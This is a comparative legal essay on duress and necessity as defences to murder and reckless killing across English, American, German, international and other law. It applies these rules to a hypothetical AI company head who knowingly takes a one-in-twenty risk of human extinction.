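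Lord Hailsham remarked that a man who kills an innocent person cannot claim to have chosen the lesser of two evils. This answers a defendant who says he was right to kill, but not one who only asks to be excused. In *Acting Under Duress*, Baker (1974) concluded that duress sometimes justifies and sometimes excuses, although she thought it reasonable for the law to classify it as an excuse. The American and German codes avoid some of this confusion by having separate provisions for justification and excuse.

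### The American codes

The Model Penal Code is a set of model criminal laws that legislatures are free to adopt. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, published it in 1962. *The American Criminal Code* (Robinson, Kussmaul and colleagues, 2015) estimates that three-quarters of American criminal codes are based in large part on it.

Section 2.09 of the Code gives a defendant a defence of duress if someone used or threatened unlawful force against her or another person, and a person of reasonable firmness in her situation would have been unable to resist. She loses the defence if she recklessly put herself in a situation where such a threat was probable. There is no exception for murder. The official commentary argues that the law is "hypocritical" if it holds people to a standard that judges are not prepared to say they could and should meet themselves. In 1884, by contrast,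 Lord Coleridge had defended setting standards that judges cannot reach.

Unlike the English defence, section 2.09 applies only to threats from people. The encyclopedia entry *Excuse* illustrates how strange this can be with two cases involving a driver and a drunk lying on the road. In one, an escaping prisoner will kill the driver unless he runs the drunk over. In the other, the driver will go over a precipice unless he does. The driver faces the same choice in both, but only the prisoner's threat can give him a defence of duress. The Code's drafters argued that when a person makes the threat, the law can at least prosecute that person, but if it excuses someone who kills because of a natural danger, it has nobody left to punish. The entry calls this answer "not wholly satisfactory", and it does seem to be more about the law's need for a culprit than about how much blame the driver deserves.

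Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, "choice of evils", is its version of necessity. It justifies an act that the defendant believes necessary to avoid a harm, provided that the harm is greater than the one the law was trying to prevent and that the legislature has not plainly ruled the defence out. The Code leaves the comparison of harms to the judge or jury, not to the defendant, which partly answers Lord Coleridge's question about who is to be the judge. The defence also applies to homicide. The commentary's example is a man who breaches a dike because nothing else will save a town, knowing that the water will drown a family in a farmhouse. The drafters thought he could fairly say that the purpose of homicide law is to save lives and that he had saved more than he took.

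The dike example challenges the traditional view that killing innocent people is forbidden even when some will die whatever happens, as Lyons points out in discussing the lifeboat case. If the example is right, killing innocent people is sometimes permitted, not merely forgivable, and a bystander may help with the digging.

A defendant who caused the emergency can still use section 3.02, but if he caused it recklessly, he can't use it against a charge of recklessness. Suppose a man recklessly starts a fire that threatens a row of houses, and deliberately burns a neighbour's property to stop it. Burning the property is justified, but the state can still prosecute him for recklessly starting the fire. This seems a sensible way to deal with people who create a danger and then take drastic measures to control it.

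### How many American states follow the Code?

Few states have accepted the Code's approach to duress and murder. At least 32 of the 50 bar duress as a defence to intentional killing. According to the textbook section *Duress as a Defense to Homicide*, 18 states expressly keep the bar by statute, and modern court decisions have reaffirmed it in at least 14 more. A few states let duress reduce murder to manslaughter, and the article *Criminal law* notes that some statutes have wording like the Code's. The Ninth Circuit's *Duress, Coercion, or Compulsion (Legal Excuse)*, which guides trial judges in nine western states, says that duress is no defence to murder in federal cases.

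Robinson and colleagues find that at least 45 of the 52 American jurisdictions (the states, the District of Columbia and the federal system) recognise a necessity, or lesser-evils, defence. Their count includes defences that judges have recognised without a statute, so it can be consistent with Hoffheimer's report, in *Codifying Necessity*, that the federal government and most states have refused to enact one. Hoffheimer calls the Code's version "bad law almost everywhere". The typical American version is stricter than the Code's, because the danger must be imminent and people who were at fault in creating it lose the defence.

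A few states also exclude certain crimes from the lesser-evils defence. Arizona, for example, excludes homicide and serious physical injury. Robinson and colleagues doubt that such exclusions change much, because a jury weighing the interests would presumably convict a murderer anyway. That is plausible when one person kills another to save himself, but much less so for the man at the dike, whom a jury might well acquit after weighing a town against a farmhouse.

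In *People v. Anderson*, the California Supreme Court gave a modern argument for the bar on duress. It reasoned that a person ordered to kill can always refuse, and that in practice refusing hardly ever makes that person's own death certain, while obeying makes the victim's death close to certain. This is a reasonable point about gunmen, who often bluff. But the textbook section argues that it seems more like a reason not to *justify* the killing than a reason not to *excuse* it. A person can be wrong to give in and still be too frightened for anyone to blame him fairly.

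State laws also differ over which killings the bar covers. Maine's *MRS Title 17-A, §103-A. Duress* denies the defence to someone who "intentionally or knowingly" committed the homicide, which seems to leave it open to someone who killed recklessly. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Duress; no defense to homicide*, a model jury instruction, mentions intentional killing, attempted killing and assault with intent to kill. But some states refuse the defence in every murder case, even where the defendant never intended a death, such as when they were forced to join in a robbery and an accomplice unexpectedly killed someone.

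### Germany

The German Criminal Code also has two provisions. Section 34 justifies an act that averts a present danger to life, limb, liberty, property or another legal interest, if nothing else can avert it. The interest that the defendant protects must *substantially* outweigh the one he harms, and the act must be an appropriate means of averting the danger. A court weighing the interests must consider their importance and the degree of danger to each.

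Section 34 of Germany's Criminal Code could justify a man in breaking the speed limit to get his dying daughter to hospital, because delay would endanger her far more than his speeding would endanger pedestrians. If, to use invented numbers, delay gave her an even chance of dying and his speeding had a one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian, the danger to her would be 500,000 times greater. Section 34 couldn't justify deliberately running over a pedestrian who was blocking the only road, because German courts and most German scholars refuse to weigh one life against another, or even against many others. Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar view in 2006 when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners.

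A 1988 decision shows how far German courts take this. Two people persuaded a policeman that an evil being called the Cat King would destroy humanity, or at least millions of people, unless he sacrificed a particular woman, whom one of them wanted dead for private reasons. He stabbed her in her flower shop, but she survived. The Federal Court of Justice held that he was guilty of attempted murder. Even if the danger had been real, it would not have justified killing her, because the law does not allow anyone to weigh lives in that way. The court also found that his mistake about the law was avoidable.

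Section 35 provides the excuse. A person acts without guilt if he commits an unlawful act, including a killing, to avert a present and otherwise unavoidable danger to the life, limb or liberty of himself, a relative or someone close to him. He has no excuse if he can fairly be expected to accept the danger, for instance because he caused it or because his job requires him to face it. Dudley and Stephens might have gone free under this section, although Dudley's duties as captain would have counted against him.

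Section 35 does not make the killing lawful, so the victim may still fight back, and a court can acquit a terrified person without conceding that he had any right to choose who should die. This addresses much of what troubled the English judges.

The two sections leave a gap, however. A person who kills one stranger to save five others has no justification under section 34, because lives cannot be weighed against each other, and no excuse under section 35, because the five are not close to him. Many German scholars would fill the gap with an unwritten excuse. Section 35 is a concession to fear and love, not a way of minimising deaths, so it helps a killer less the more impartial his motives are.

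### Canada, Australia and South Africa

The former British colonies inherited the same bar, but not all of them kept it. Canada's Criminal Code denies duress to people who commit murder themselves. In *R v Paquette* (1976), Canada's Supreme Court held that this exclusion does not apply to helpers, who can use the broader judge-made defence. Paquette had driven two armed men to a robbery because one of them threatened him, and they killed a bystander. Canada therefore still distinguishes killers from helpers, much as the House of Lords did in *Lynch* before abandoning the distinction in *Howe*. Chapman and Lemieux open an article on the Canadian defence with a warning from *Lynch* that judges sitting in safety should not demand heroism that nobody could fairly have expected even of a resolute person at the moment of choice.

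The Canadian court has been more cautious about necessity. In *R v Latimer* (2001) it rejected the necessity defence of a father who had killed his severely disabled daughter to end her pain. The judges found it hard to imagine a homicide that would be proportionate to the harm it avoided, but they did not rule out the possibility.

Australian criminal laws differ on whether duress is a defence to murder. Victoria allows the defence if the threat was of death or really serious injury, and the federal criminal code allows it too. Queensland's code does not.

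South Africa's highest court at the time rejected the bar in *S v Goliath* (1972). A man with a knife threatened to stab Goliath unless he tied up another man, whom the attacker then stabbed to death. The court held that duress could be a complete defence to murder, because the criminal law should not demand more of a person than ordinary people can manage. The English judges in *Howe* knew of such arguments but still expected people under duress to act heroically.

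### Erdemović

Because national laws differed, an international court eventually had to choose between them in the case of Dražen Erdemović, a young Bosnian Croat in a unit of the Bosnian Serb army. On 16 July 1995 his commanders sent the unit to a farm at Branjevo, where buses were bringing Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. The soldiers shot them in groups all day, killing about 1,200. Erdemović, who had a wife and a baby son, said that he had refused at first and that his commander had told him to hand over his rifle and line up with the victims. He estimated that he had killed about seventy people. Later that day he refused to take part in another massacre and was not shot for refusing.

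Dražen Erdemović pleaded guilty before the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which sentenced him to ten years in prison. Most of what the tribunal knew about his part in the killings came from his own confession. In October 1997, the appeal judges held by three to two that duress could not be a complete defence for a soldier charged with a war crime or a crime against humanity that involved killing innocent people.

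Two of the majority, Judges McDonald and Vohrah, found no rule in international custom and then surveyed national laws. Countries with codes in the continental European tradition generally allowed duress as a defence to any crime, while most countries with English-style law excluded murder. Because these laws conflicted, the judges decided the question on policy grounds. They reasoned that the laws of war exist to protect the vulnerable, and that a defence for soldiers who kill innocents would weaken that protection. A court could still consider the threats when sentencing. The tribunal had no mandatory life sentence, so its bar could be much less harsh in practice than the English one.

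Judge Antonio Cassese, an Italian, reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. He thought that international law had a general rule allowing duress, and that this rule applied to killing because nobody had proved an exception. He also objected to judges using policy to fill a gap in the law against a defendant. He wrote that the law should reflect what society can reasonably expect of people and should not demand "acts of martyrdom".

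Cassese would still have allowed the defence only if the threat was immediate and grave, the defendant had no other way out and had not got himself into the situation voluntarily, and the crime was the lesser of two evils. He thought a person who killed an innocent to save his own life would hardly ever meet the last condition, but might meet it if others would have killed the victims anyway, because refusing would then have saved nobody and added his own death. Judge Stephen, the other dissenter, reasoned similarly.

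Cassese's point that the victims would have died anyway is powerful in the case of a firing squad, where one soldier's refusal would probably not have saved them. It also appeals to anyone who says that rivals will do the same thing regardless. But Cassese was discussing a man with a gun pointed at him, and he required all the conditions for duress to be met together.

The judges sent Erdemović's case back because he hadn't understood the charge he had pleaded guilty to, not because of their answer on duress. He then pleaded guilty to a war crime instead, and in 1998 the tribunal sentenced him to five years in prison, counting the threats in his favour.

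### The Rome Statute and Ongwen

Less than a year after the appeal judgment, governments agreed in Rome on the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Its rule on duress, Article 31(1)(d), is closer to Cassese's view and has no exception for killing. It covers threats of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, whether they come from people or from circumstances beyond the defendant's control. The defendant must act "necessarily and reasonably" to avoid the threat, and must not *intend* to cause a greater harm than the one he is trying to avoid.

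The article combines ideas that German law keeps apart, because its requirement of a threat to the defendant or another person resembles an excuse, while its comparison of harms resembles a justification. Unusually, the comparison concerns the harm that the defendant intends. A soldier who shoots seventy people to save himself intends the greater harm, unless a court accepts Cassese's argument that they would have died anyway. Someone who recklessly risks seventy lives does not intend those deaths, so he could pass that part of the test, and a court would have to rely on the word "reasonably" to reject his defence.

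The court's main decision on the article concerned Dominic Ongwen. The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, abducted him when he was about nine, and he rose to command one of its brigades. His lawyers argued that he had lived since childhood under the threat of death from the group's leader, Joseph Kony. In February 2021 the trial judges convicted him of 61 crimes, including murders, and later sentenced him to 25 years.

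The judges accepted that Ongwen had suffered greatly as a child, but rejected duress. The article requires the threatened harm itself to be imminent or continuing, and a general danger that something terrible might happen one day is not enough. They found that he had not faced such a threat when he committed the crimes, because he was a senior commander who sometimes disobeyed Kony without being killed for it, and he had had chances to escape, as others did. The appeal judges upheld the convictions in December 2022. Because the plea failed at the first step, the case did not settle when, if ever, the killing of innocent people could pass the comparison of harms.

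### One act under every legal system

An extinction risk would fall on people in all of these legal systems at once. If the head of the AI company in California takes the one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone, people in Munich, Melbourne and Johannesburg are in as much danger as people in San Francisco. Many countries claim the power to try crimes that take effect on their territory, so in theory several could prosecute the same person for the same act and rule differently on the same defence. In practice the company would deal mostly with the law of the place where it chose to build.

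That choice of place can't settle what the company may do to everyone else. If California only excused the company's head, people in Munich could still object that they were being wronged and try to prevent it. A justification would take that objection away, and California's legislators have no obvious authority to do that for people in Munich. A company that wants permission to endanger the whole world therefore needs a justification that people elsewhere have reason to accept.

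Fewer legal systems justify such killings than excuse them. Most of the systems that reject the bar do so out of sympathy for a person in terror, and they usually require an immediate threat to that person or someone else. The Model Penal Code justifies killing some people to save more, but few legislatures have adopted its rule in full. German judges would not accept that justification even if the killing saved millions.

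The variation among legal systems also counts against the view that the bar is a moral truth every decent legal system recognises. South Africa and Victoria still take murder seriously, though both allow duress to be considered as a defence to it. But the disagreement doesn't settle which rule should apply to an act that affects everyone. Judges McDonald and Vohrah responded to the disagreement by adopting the stricter rule and Judge Cassese by adopting the more lenient one, and each needed a further reason. For a worldwide danger, one reason for the stricter rule is that a lenient one exposes people whose own laws would have protected them. However, a strict rule may also deny everyone whatever good the technology would have done.

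Most of these rules were written with killings in mind. Maine's bar depends on whether the defendant killed intentionally or knowingly, and under the Rome Statute a court compares the harm the defendant intended with the harm he faced. Of the provisions compared, only section 34 of the German code expressly requires a court to consider how great the danger was on each side.

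## Does the bar cover risking death, or only intended killing?

English law applies the bar to particular crimes, and a person who only risks a death has usually committed a different one. The CPS tells its lawyers that duress is a defence to every crime except murder, attempted murder and treason involving the death of the sovereign. That list does not include manslaughter, causing death by dangerous driving or the endangerment offences. Murder and attempted murder both require intention, so someone who only risks a stranger's life can plead duress even if the stranger dies.

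The bar doesn't cover exactly those cases where the defendant intends to kill. People who conspire to murder intend a death, but the CPS cites *R v Ness and Awan* (2011) for the rule that they may plead duress. A man who kneecaps someone on a gang's orders loses the defence if the victim dies, though he meant only to injure. The bar doesn't depend on the probability of death either. A driver who flees from gunmen down a crowded street, thinking he has a one in three chance of killing somebody, keeps the defence, although he has much more reason to expect a death than the kneecapper.

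### Drivers in a hurry to escape

English judges worked out how duress applies to dangerous acts in a series of cases about drivers. The first was *R v Willer* (1986), which the Court of Appeal described in *Regina v Francis Gerald Conway* (1988). Willer was driving up a narrow road when he met a gang of twenty or thirty youths, one of whom shouted a threat to kill him. They surrounded the car, and one dived on a passenger in the back. Willer escaped by mounting the pavement and driving through a small gap into a shopping precinct at about 10 miles per hour. The trial judge ruled out necessity, so Willer pleaded guilty to reckless driving. The appeal judges quashed the conviction because the jury should have been allowed to decide whether circumstances had forced him to drive as he did.

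Conway's driving was much more dangerous. Two men came towards his parked car, and his passenger, Tonna, shouted at him to drive off. According to the police, Conway drove at over 40 miles per hour down a very narrow road lined with parked cars, forced another driver onto the pavement, and went through a "No Entry" sign round a blind corner. The men were plain-clothes police officers with a warrant for Tonna, but Conway said he had taken them for killers. A few weeks earlier, someone had shot a man who was in a vehicle with Tonna, and Conway understood that Tonna had been the intended target.

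Conway was sentenced to six months in prison, but the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction too, because nobody had told the jury about duress of circumstances. The judges thought the jury would have been unlikely to acquit him even if it had been told. They also refused to recognise any wider defence, "bearing [in] mind that reckless driving can kill". They treated the danger to other people's lives as a reason to keep the defence narrow, whereas the Lords in *Howe* had treated the victim's death as a reason to remove it.

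The third case concerned a driver who may not have endangered anyone. In *Regina v Martin (Colin)* (1988), a disqualified driver took his stepson to work because the boy had overslept and might lose his job. The driver's wife, who had suicidal tendencies, was threatening to kill herself if he refused. The Court of Appeal allowed his appeal and set out the test that English courts still use, which is whether the defendant acted "reasonably and proportionately" to avoid a threat of death or serious injury. The threatened death could come from murder, suicide or an accident. The judges gave the example of a disqualified driver whose wife has a heart attack at the wheel in remote countryside.

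### Hijackers

Passengers on a hijacked aircraft are in far more danger than shoppers beside a car moving at 10 miles per hour. In *R v Abdul-Hussain* (1998), the defendants had hijacked a plane because they feared being sent back to Iraq and killed. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider duress because the danger was not close enough in time, but the Court of Appeal allowed their appeals. According to the encyclopedia article *Duress in English law*, the court held that the defence was available if the hijacking was a reasonable and proportionate response to an imminent danger of death or serious injury, even if the danger was not immediate. The judges remarked that if Anne Frank had stolen a car to escape from Amsterdam, English law would not have expected her to wait for the Gestapo to knock on the door.

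The danger to the passengers therefore counted in deciding whether the response was proportionate, but it did not rule out the plea. *Hasan* later tightened the timing requirement, so that the defendant must expect the harm immediately or almost immediately. A hijacker's plea on the same facts might fail today for that reason, but the bar would still not apply.

A later group of hijackers forced a plane to fly from Afghanistan to Stansted via Moscow. The LCCSA, the London criminal solicitors' association, reports that they said they were still under duress after landing, because they feared that troops would storm the plane and that they would be sent back. The prosecution replied that they could have released the passengers on arrival. One jury could not agree and a second convicted them, but the Law Gazette reports that the Court of Appeal allowed their appeals because the trial judge had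 wrongly required evidence that the danger was or might have been real, when a belief in it could be enough. After *Hasan*, that belief must also be reasonable.

### When somebody dies

None of these cases involved a death, so a prosecutor could have argued that the defence should not apply when the risk causes one. The Court of Appeal of Jamaica addressed that argument in *Regina v. Rhone Warren* (2000). Warren was supervising roadworks when, he said, six men with machetes who had already wounded another supervisor came towards him, calling him a police informer. He drove away and they chased him. He skidded on gravel at a corner and hit two women standing on the roadside bank, killing one of them. The prosecution charged him with manslaughter, but the jury convicted him of the lesser crime of causing death by dangerous driving.

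The judges said the law could excuse a person who, to save his own life, is reckless about whether someone else dies. They said the bar exists because nobody ought to take another person's life to save his own, but murder requires a particular intention that manslaughter does not. They therefore held that duress of circumstances was a defence to manslaughter by driving as well as to the lesser offence.

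That distinction is correct as law, but it doesn't explain why intention should matter so much to the woman at the roadside, whose life was worth as much as Warren's whether he aimed at her or not. A better explanation might be that Warren did not need her to die. He would have escaped just as well if the car had missed her, whereas Dudley and Stephens could save themselves only by killing Parker.

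Warren still lost his appeal. The trial judge had not explained the defence properly, but the appeal judges were satisfied that a properly instructed jury would have convicted him anyway. They noted that he claimed to have driven at only 35 miles per hour, and that the only other car known to have arrived took the women to hospital. They reduced his sentence from five years to three.

The Jamaican judges did reject one argument that could have defeated the defendant more easily. In the English case of *R v Denton* (1987), a driver said he was fleeing from pursuers but had driven carefully. The court held that he could not plead necessity, because on his own account he had needed only to drive, "not to drive recklessly". The Jamaican judges thought this was too strict, since a jury might disbelieve a driver about his speed and still believe him about the chase. An AI company could face the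 same difficulty if it told a court both that its work was safe and that it had been forced to do something dangerous.

The defendant in *The King v Nathan Phair* (2022), decided by the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland, had much less claim to sympathy. Phair took money from a man named Toher for cocaine he never supplied. The next night Toher found him sitting in a car with two young women and smashed the windscreen with a metal bar. Phair drove off, and Toher chased him for about twelve miles, hitting the back of his car at least three times. Phair reached about 100 miles per hour in a village with a 30 limit, then lost control further on and hit a tree. One of the women, his girlfriend Natasha Carruthers, died, and the other was seriously injured.

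The trial judge let the jury consider duress of circumstances on the charge of causing death by dangerous driving, and nobody disputed that he was right to do so. He gave the jury questions like those in *Hasan*, including whether Phair had voluntarily put himself where he ought to have expected threats that might compel him to commit a crime. The prosecution pointed out that nobody had used any of the four phones in the car to call the police. The jury convicted Phair, and he received eleven years in total for this and his other offences.

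On appeal, Phair's lawyers argued that the question about voluntary exposure applied only when a criminal orders someone to commit a crime. Toher had not told Phair to speed. The judges rejected this argument. They reasoned that a man who cheats a drug buyer should expect revenge, and should also expect that he might have to break the law to get away. So Phair could lose the defence for his own part in creating the danger, but not because his driving had killed someone.

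### What replaces the bar

A defendant who has only taken a risk must therefore meet the ordinary conditions of duress, and the risk must be proportionate to the harm he was trying to avoid. Willer's slow drive through the gap seems easy to defend on this test, but Phair's driving at 100 miles per hour past houses and a pub does not. The jury in Phair's case gave no reasons, however, and may have convicted him on another ground.

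These courts have not said how to compare two uncertain harms. One method is to multiply the size of each by its probability. Suppose a driver thinks his pursuers have an even chance of killing him, and that speeding away has a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing a pedestrian. On average he avoids half a death and risks one hundredth of one, so speeding away looks proportionate. By this method, a one-in-twenty chance of killing eight billion people counts as 400 million deaths, and hardly anything except another danger to the whole world could outweigh it.

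Some judges have been willing to let juries consider dangers of that breadth. In *R v Barkshire & Ors* (2011), environmental protesters who had planned to occupy a coal-fired power station argued that they wanted to prevent death and serious injury to others from burning coal. The prosecution said that no such defence existed in law, but the judge would not rule out necessity or duress of circumstances. The jury heard that the threatened person could be "anyone anywhere in the world". It convicted the protesters, and the Court of Appeal later quashed the convictions because the prosecution had failed to disclose evidence from an undercover policeman. The judge's ruling would be more useful to someone who breaks into an AI company's data centre than to the head of the company, because the protesters claimed to be preventing a global danger and were not creating one.

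Pressure on a defendant can also affect the verdict without a plea of duress. Recklessness means taking an *unreasonable* risk, so if the jury thinks the risk was reasonable, there is no crime to excuse. Conway's lawyers argued similarly that a driver who takes a risk that a prudent person would take in an emergency is not driving recklessly. The Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that the jury could not acquit just because it found Conway's explanation reasonable. He had to show the kind of danger that duress requires. The difference between showing that a risk was reasonable and showing that kind of danger could decide the case for a developer whose rivals put it under commercial pressure but do not threaten violence.

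### American murder without intention

The bar can cover people who risk killing someone in places where murder does not require an intention to kill or seriously injure. The best-known example is the Pennsylvania case *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946). Malone, who was seventeen, put one cartridge into a revolver and suggested to a thirteen-year-old friend, William Long, that they play what he called "Russian poker". He held the gun to Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The gun fired on the third pull, and Long died two days later. Malone said he had not expected it to go off.

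The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld Malone's conviction for second-degree murder. It held that a person can have the malice required for murder if he does something grossly reckless for no good reason, when he must expect that death is likely. It calculated that the chance of death had been at least 60 per cent, because Malone had pulled the trigger three times on a gun with five chambers. The court did not say whether a single pull, with a 20 per cent chance of death, would have been enough for malice.

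The Model Penal Code later put the idea in more modern language. Under section 210.2, a reckless killing is murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life", and otherwise it is manslaughter. Many states have adopted some form of extreme-indifference murder.

Suppose a gunman had told Malone to play the game or die. Pennsylvania's present code follows the Model Penal Code on duress and makes no exception for murder, so Malone could put the threat to a jury, which could acquit him. He would not have that defence to a murder charge in California. The California Supreme Court held in *Anderson* that duress is no defence to any form of murder, and murder there includes killing someone by an act that the defendant knows to be dangerous to life and does in conscious disregard of the danger.

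Colorado's murder law fits a danger to the public even better. A person commits first-degree murder there if he knowingly creates a grave risk of death and kills someone, in circumstances that show "universal malice" and extreme indifference to human life *generally*. That describes a man who fires into a crowd without caring whom he hits better than it describes Malone, who endangered one particular friend. Colorado does not allow duress as a defence to the most serious class of felony, which includes this kind of murder. Washington State also treats killing with extreme indifference as first-degree murder, and it bars duress as a defence to manslaughter as well as murder. Someone who is threatened into recklessly killing another person there may therefore have no defence of duress, even if he is guilty only of manslaughter.

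Nearly all these rules apply only after someone has died. Attempted murder usually requires an intention to kill, and most American courts hold that it cannot be committed recklessly. Colorado unusually recognises attempted extreme-indifference murder, but the attempt is a lower class of felony, for which the duress statute does not exclude the defence. An endangerment charge would not normally trigger the bar either. If the head of the AI company released a dangerous system in California and it killed a thousand people, a prosecutor could at least consider a murder charge, to which the bar on duress would apply. The bar would not apply to the risk the company had taken before anyone died.

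### Probable death in Australia, possible death in South Africa

In 1983 Douglas Crabbe, a lorry driver, was thrown out of a motel bar near Uluru, in central Australia, then drove his lorry through the bar's wall and killed five people. In *R v Crabbe* (1985), the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, held that a person who does a fatal act is guilty of murder if he knew that it would probably, not just possibly, cause death or really serious injury. The trial judge had set the test too low, so Crabbe got a new trial, and a second jury convicted him.

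The Australian judges added that the act must lack lawful justification or excuse. A surgeon who competently performs a dangerous but necessary operation commits no crime if the patient dies, even if she thought death was probable. Courts therefore do some weighing of reasons before they consider the defence of duress.

Whether duress is then available depends on the state. In New South Wales, the statutory definition of murder includes "reckless indifference to human life", which requires foresight that death is probable. The Scottish Law Commission's *Report on the Mental Element in Homicide* (2025) cites a 1977 New South Wales appeal decision confirming that duress is no defence to murder. Victoria follows *Crabbe* on recklessness but has allowed duress as a complete defence to murder since 2005. New Zealand bars duress for murder by statute, and its definition of murder includes some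 killings by a person who pursued an unlawful aim by means he knew were likely to cause death.

South African law requires less foresight. A person commits murder there if he foresaw that his act might kill, accepted that possibility and went ahead. In *S v Humphreys* (2013), the deciding issue was whether the driver had accepted the risk. Humphreys drove a minibus full of schoolchildren past a line of cars waiting at a closed level crossing near Cape Town. A train hit it, and ten children died. The trial court convicted him of murder. The Supreme Court of Appeal agreed that he had foreseen the danger, but it replaced the convictions with culpable homicide, the South African equivalent of manslaughter. He had crossed safely this way before and probably thought he would again. Accepting that the train would hit the minibus would have meant accepting his own death too, and nothing suggested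 that he had.

The head of the AI company could argue much the same, that he foresaw the possibility of extinction but expected to avoid it, since it would kill him too. That might save him from a murder conviction in South Africa. Even if it did not, the bar would not prevent him from pleading duress, because South Africa allows duress as a defence to murder.

### Wicked recklessness in Scotland

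Under Scots law, a jury can convict someone of murder without finding that he intended to kill. The nineteenth-century definition, which the Scottish Law Commission quotes, also covers a killer whose "wicked recklessness" shows him to be so depraved that he does not care what happens. That could easily describe someone who endangers everybody on Earth, but judges have since narrowed the definition.

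In *HM Advocate v Purcell* (2007), a driver fleeing the police ran over and killed a ten-year-old boy crossing the road on a green light. Three judges held that wicked recklessness required an intention to injure somebody, and that the driver had none. He pleaded guilty to culpable homicide. The paper *Reforming Wicked Recklessness in the Scottish Crime of Murder* argues that, because of decisions like this, the law cannot treat a death from extreme risk-taking as murder unless there was also an assault. It favours a test of "callous recklessness" instead.

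In the Scottish Law Commission's consultation, ten respondents thought that wicked recklessness had not required an intention to injure before *Purcell*, and four thought that it should require one. In a survey for the Commission, members of the public were inclined to call some reckless killings murder, such as those by a man who pushed a concrete block onto a busy motorway to make a political point and by someone who started a fire in an empty flat to frighten a person. They were divided about a killing by a driver trying to get away from the police.

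As a compromise, the Commission proposed that murder should require either intentional killing or an assault together with "an utter disregard for whether a person lives or dies". This relies on *Kirkup v HM Advocate*, which recently held that an assault is a deliberate attack and needs no intention to injure. Under the proposed test, a man who hides a bomb on an aircraft could be guilty of murder because he has assaulted anyone who might be on board, but a motorist who overtakes on a blind corner could not, because he has attacked nobody. Scottish Legal News reports that the draft bill would make it culpable homicide to kill someone by endangering people with utter disregard for the consequences. A company that builds a dangerous system without attacking anyone would be closer to the motorist than to the bomber.

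If the killing did count as murder, it is uncertain whether a Scottish court would apply the bar, because no appeal court has decided the point. In one case a trial judge told the jury that coercion, the Scottish name for duress by threats, was no defence to murder, but none of the defendants had pleaded it. In *HM Advocate v Anderson* (2006), another judge told a jury that necessity was a complete defence to murder. He said that a person may use reasonable means to escape a life-threatening situation "even if he knows" that they might cause serious injury or death. The jury acquitted Anderson, and the prosecution did not appeal. The direction concerned a person who might kill while escaping, so it helps someone who risks causing death more than someone who chooses a victim.

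Twelve of the thirteen respondents to the Commission's question on necessity wanted it to be a defence to murder, and nine of thirteen said the same of coercion. The Commission still recommended leaving both questions to the courts, partly because nobody had shown it a homicide case in which the lack of either defence had caused an injustice.

### How small a risk counts?

These tests use words such as "probable" and "grave", and hardly any give numbers. English law is clearest about very high probabilities, because under *Woollin* a jury may infer intention only from a virtual certainty, and one chance in twenty is far below that. If the head of the company believed that the system was virtually certain to kill people, and someone died, he could be guilty of murder in England and the bar would apply.

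"Probable" may not mean more than 50 per cent. In *Boughey v The Queen* (1986), the High Court of Australia considered Tasmania's definition of murder, which covers some acts that the killer knew or ought to have known were "likely" to cause death. Most of the judges took "likely" to mean a real and not remote chance, whether above or below 50 per cent. It would not be absurd to argue that one in twenty is a real chance, although this would stretch the distinction in *Crabbe* between the probable and the merely possible.

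Under section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk and doing so grossly deviates from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. A court must consider the nature and purpose of his conduct and the circumstances he knew about. The surgeon's risk may be substantial but it is justifiable, while someone who takes a much smaller risk for fun has a weaker case.

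In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court held that a risk can be substantial even if its probability is well below 50 per cent, because the size of the possible harm matters too. For example, a person who points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at someone's head and pulls the trigger takes a substantial risk, although the chance of death is no more than one in six. Hall, a trained ski racer, was skiing very fast and out of control when he hit and killed another skier. The lower courts stopped his prosecution for reckless manslaughter because they thought a death had not been likely enough, but the Supreme Court sent the case to trial.

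A one-in-twenty risk is less than a third of the revolver's one-in-six risk, but the revolver can kill only one person. If the size of the harm counts, as it did in *Hall*, a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone must be substantial, and so must a chance many times smaller. The question would then be whether the risk was justifiable, and the developer's reasons for taking it would matter a great deal.

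The thresholds for murder are higher in theory, and Californian courts have described the necessary danger as a high probability of death. But in *People v. Watson* (1981), the California Supreme Court allowed a murder charge against a drunk driver who had sped through a town and killed a woman and her young daughter. Even a very bad drunk driver probably has less than a one in twenty chance of killing somebody on a particular journey. Courts seem to consider how obvious the danger was and how little reason there was to create it, as well as the probability of death. So a developer could not rely on a low probability alone to avoid liability for extreme-indifference murder, but a serious reason for taking the risk would probably help.

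### The English proposals of June 2026

The Law Commission's plan to divide murder in England and Wales into two degrees would keep reckless killing out of murder, because second-degree murder would still require an intention to cause serious injury. Manslaughter would be a third tier with three categories, including reckless manslaughter.

The Commission acknowledges a substantial body of opinion that reckless killing is among the most serious forms of killing. In its public announcement, it places reckless manslaughter at the "top end" of manslaughter, but below both degrees of murder. In its 2006 report, it had recommended treating a reckless killing as second-degree murder if the killer knew of a serious risk of death and intended to cause some injury, or the fear or risk of injury.

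The Commission's test of recklessness sets no minimum probability, and it depends partly on what the defendant believed. If the head of the AI company honestly believed that a careless rival was about to build the same system, the jury would have to take that belief into account, even though nobody had threatened him with death. The jury could still find that he had acted unreasonably. Competitive pressure would therefore be easier to raise under this test than under duress.

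The proposals concern the offences and leave the bar to the Commission's later paper on defences. If Parliament adopted them and kept the bar for murder, the bar would still not apply to an English defendant who had only taken a risk, however many people he killed.

The table compares current law in these places. "Reckless" here covers killings in which the defendant knew of the danger but did not aim to kill.

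| Jurisdiction | Can a reckless killing be murder? | Is duress then barred? |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, Northern Ireland | No, unless the killer intended serious harm | The bar does not apply to manslaughter or driving offences |
| Jamaica | No, unless the killer intended serious harm | The bar does not apply to manslaughter by driving |
| Scotland | Yes, for wicked recklessness, but since *Purcell* apparently only if the killer attacked someone | Unsettled |
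| Pennsylvania | Yes, for gross recklessness, as in *Malone* | No |
| California | Yes, if the killer knew the act endangered life and disregarded the danger | Yes |
| Colorado | Yes, for extreme indifference to human life generally | Yes |
| Washington State | Yes, for extreme indifference to human life | Yes, and for manslaughter too |
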